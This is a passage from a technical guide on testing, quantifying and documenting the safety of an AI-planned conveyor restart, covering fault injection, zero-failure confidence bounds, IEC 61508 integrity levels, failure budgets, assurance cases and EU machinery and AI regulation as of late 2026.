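Deleting conditions from the list tests only those that somebody thought of. To look for missing ones, engineers can ask cleaners and maintenance staff, who didn't write the list, to try to get the dummy's hand caught while every listed condition is true. If they succeed, the list or the model needs work, but the list may still be incomplete even if they fail.

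Faults can also combine, and these six kinds make 15 pairs. Testing should start with the pairs that include a hidden fault. A magnet can stay taped to a door switch unnoticed for months, long enough for the motor's power switch to fail as well.

An injected fault can miss its target, and the test then looks like a success. D'Agati and colleagues changed the line's state up to 100 milliseconds after validation to see whether a change between the gateway's last check and the release would go undetected. On their main testbed, that interval lasted one to two milliseconds, and none of the changes fell within it. The experiment therefore measured the interval's length, but not what happens when the state changes during it. In another test, with 10,000 registered conditions, the store was so slow that none of the 100 undone pauses fell between validation and the check. Testers should record when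 each fault took effect and discard the trials in which it came too early or late.

The team also crashed parts of the system. The log lost no commands, and no command took effect twice, but the actuators were software stand-ins. To check this for JOG, testers would have to measure how far a real belt moved.

### What to count

Testers should decide before each trial whether the command should go through, as D'Agati and colleagues did. Otherwise they are judging the check by its own log. They also need an independent record of what the machine did, such as readings from a belt speed sensor that isn't connected to the store.

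| Measure | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Stale releases | Commands released with a false condition | Commands whose conditions became false before release |
| Stale effects | Belt starts with a false condition | Commands whose conditions became false before the belt would have started |
| False refusals | Valid commands that the system refused | All valid commands |
| Near misses | Admitted starts followed by an emergency stop, a curtain trip or a motor overload | All admitted starts |
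| Harm | Contacts with the dummy above a set force | All admitted starts |

No single row is enough to test the safety claim. Every series of faults needs matching trials with valid commands, to expose a gate that rejects everything. A stale release does no damage if the controller then rejects the command, and the cleaner's hose can cause harm without any stale effect.

False refusals can also reduce safety, since staff may bypass a check that keeps stopping production. When D'Agati and colleagues slowed the network, their system released no outdated command, but it refused valid ones whenever the delay exceeded the freshness window. They recommend basing the window on measured delays.

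Speed is a poor substitute for these measures. In the same experiments, the fastest guard that checked conditions never refreshed its cache and released every outdated command. XAIR was the slowest and released none of them.

### What zero failures show

The calculation for the warehouse vehicle's 299 test stops leads to a general rule. If each action fails with a small probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean trials is roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

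p ≤ 3/n.

The lunar robot completed 21,000 trials without a failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at one in 7,000. If each trial stood for one action, a machine acting once a minute could still fail about every five days. A single failure in n trials would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

D'Agati and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, 3.84/(n + 3.84). For the 1,100 trials in which no command with a controller-side check acted on a paused line, their formula gives 0.35% instead of 0.27%.

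It is easy to choose the wrong n when calculating an upper bound on a gate's failure rate. In a replay of a factory's production log, the same team sent 2,000 decisions through each gate after a simulated wait of 30 minutes. Only 35 of the decisions had become outdated, and XAIR released none of them. The upper bound on its rate of failing to block an outdated decision is therefore 9.9%, with n = 35. Using n = 2,000 gives an upper bound of 0.15%, which is the rate of such failures among all decisions and is valid for a plant with the same mix of decisions.

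The trials must also be independent and resemble real operation. A thousand restarts with the same dummy in the same position are closer to one independent trial than to a thousand. Trials within one test campaign share timing and equipment, so D'Agati and colleagues repeated their main timing tests in five campaigns and reported the range of results.

### Failure rates in the standards

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety equipment, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For safety functions that work continuously or often, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. By the 3/n rule, showing these rates through testing alone would take the following times:

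| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

At one action a minute, one failure in 7,000 actions is one failure every 117 hours, which is more than 800 times the limit for SIL 1. The machine's actual failure rate may be much lower, but 21,000 trials are too few to show it.

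With 1,000 identical stations, the three million hours for SIL 2 would take about four months. But the stations would have to stay unchanged throughout, because a new language model or controller program would restart the count.

Manufacturers of safety equipment therefore rely on more than testing. They calculate hardware failure rates from data on the components and how the circuits combine them, and they follow prescribed design and review methods to limit software errors. Nobody has comparable failure data for a language model that plans restarts. Engineers can leave the planner out of the calculation by assuming that it sends the worst command at the worst moment, then showing that the door switch, the curtain and the motor's power switch still protect the operator.

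### A failure budget

A budget shows where improvements are worth the effort. Suppose that in one action out of 1,000 a condition is false but a wrong reading lets the command pass. Suppose also that a change that makes a condition false comes every 100 seconds on average, and that the unprotected interval is 20 milliseconds. The late changes then add

0.02 s / 100 s = 0.0002,

or 2 in 10,000 actions. These numbers are invented, but they allow a comparison of possible improvements:

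| Failures per 10,000 actions | False readings | Late changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Gateway two milliseconds faster | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 |
| Last check in the controller | 10 | About 0 | About 10 |
| False readings ten times rarer | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A faster gateway barely helps here, and even eliminating the whole interval helps much less than a better sensor. The most useful improvement can differ at another plant. If a condition became false every second, the same 20 milliseconds would add about 200 failures in 10,000 actions, and where the last check happens would matter most. D'Agati and colleagues estimate that, with one such change per second, the gap of a few milliseconds between their gateway's check and the release would let through about one command in 1,000.

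Adding the two columns is safe even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of two things happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. Multiplying probabilities is much riskier. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous start in 100. If its failures were independent of the others, only 0.12 starts in 10,000 would get past both the check and the monitor. But if the monitor uses the same light curtain as the check, half of the false readings might deceive both:

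| Cause | Starts that get past both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| False readings that deceive both | 5 |
| Other false readings | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Late changes | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 |
| Total | 5.07 |

The shared curtain makes the result about 42 times worse. Engineers call this a common cause failure. According to IEC's summary of changes, the upcoming third edition of IEC 61508-2 adds requirements on such failures.

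The budget also has no number for conditions that nobody listed or for errors in the plant model. Their rows should be marked "unknown", since leaving them out amounts to entering zero.

### Writing the assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. A table by D'Agati and colleagues is a good starting point for one. It lists what each XAIR guarantee requires and what happens if that requirement fails. For example, XAIR can guarantee that commands meet their deadlines at the last check only if the clocks agree to within a set limit. Otherwise, a command that is too old can pass.

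XAIR can't check most of these requirements while it runs, so an assurance case should also name who watches each assumption:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Who watches it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The belt doesn't start with the far door open. | Start attempts with the door open | The switch reports the door's true position. | A technician opens the door every week and checks the signal. | The technician locks off the power. |
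| The belt doesn't start on a paused line. | Pauses at many moments before the start | Only the controller changes the mode. | A separate program compares mode changes with the controller's log. | The agent loses permission to restart the belt. |
| The belt stops before a hand reaches it. | Stopping tests with a full load and a worn brake | The stop takes at most 180 milliseconds. | The controller times every stop. | The motor stays off until someone repairs the brake. |
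| The belt doesn't drag loose objects. | None | Nobody leaves a hose on the belt. | Nobody | The belt can pull the hose into someone. |

The last row shows the plant's manager that the claim has no support, so the manager can order a power lock for cleaning or knowingly accept the risk. The frequency of tests matters too. If a technician tests the door switch once a week, a magnet taped there on Monday may cause the check to pass wrongly until the following Monday.

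After the tests, a statement for the conveyor might read:

> At assembly station 4, RESUME does not start the belt while the line is paused, the far door is open or something interrupts the front curtain. If a hand crosses the curtain while the belt is running, the belt stops within 180 milliseconds, before the hand can reach it. This applies to trained staff, parts of up to two kilograms and belt speeds of up to 0.1 metres per second, as long as the door switch, the curtain and the motor's power switch work. In 3,000 independent attempts to start the belt with the line paused, the door open or the curtain interrupted, it never moved. Under the test conditions, the failure rate is therefore below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The claim does not cover cleaning, objects on the belt or people who are still inside the guards after a reset. It lapses when anyone changes the controller's program,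 the drive or the guards.

An overclaiming version is much shorter:

> The agent verifies every safety precondition before it acts, and 3,000 tests without a failure prove that the station is safe.

In the short version, "every" can only mean every condition on the list, and the tests covered three of them. The short version also attributes the controller's protection to the agent and leaves out everything that can happen after the belt starts. It has no expiry condition, so it will still seem to apply if someone fits a faster motor next year, even though that change would make the long version lapse.

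### What official texts ask for in late 2026

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other US agencies and partners in six other countries. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

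CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. That person can catch a bad plan, but the controller still has to recheck the conditions after approval. Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. The agency recommends starting tests outside production and connecting real hardware later. It accepts simulated controllers where physical effects don't need modelling. At the station, simulated controllers would be enough to test dropped replies, but not the stopping distance.

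The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding on manufacturers and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Several of its requirements bear directly on RESUME:

- The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, a warning must give people time to leave or to prevent the start.
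- A machine in automatic mode may restart without human intervention only if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation.
- Hardware faults, errors in the control logic and lost network connections must not lead to hazardous situations either.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space.

These rules concern the hazard, so a log of passed checks would presumably not be enough to show compliance. The regulation does not ban machine learning from safety functions, but, as a European Parliament summary explains, it requires third-party assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning.

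In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In August 2026, the Machinery Regulation still had no harmonised standards on AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an overview by a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe.

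The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which determines which AI systems in machines will face the new requirements. An AI system that only automates or optimises work doesn't perform a safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people. A planner that restarts a conveyor is arguably outside the definition if other equipment blocks every dangerous start, and inside it if people's safety depends on the planner choosing correctly. An AI camera that watches for hands falls more clearly inside the definition, because the European Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm.

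The technical standards are less settled. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO revised it in 2025. IEC 62061 covers the control systems of machines in general, and IEC (2026) published its latest version in March. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the first part of its third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to a status page for the IEC standard. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

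The new edition divides AI into technology classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and check with existing functional-safety methods, while class II needs additional methods. A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, applies IEC 61508 to class I, and to class II only with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, which isn't finished. The third part of TS 22440, which contains examples, was still a project at ISO/IEC when the comment period closed in April 2026. The draft's scope doesn't mention class III, which covers AI for which no adequate methods are known. A general-purpose language model would probably belong in class III, so a manufacturer could hardly use IEC 61508 to justify putting one in charge of the conveyor's emergency stop.
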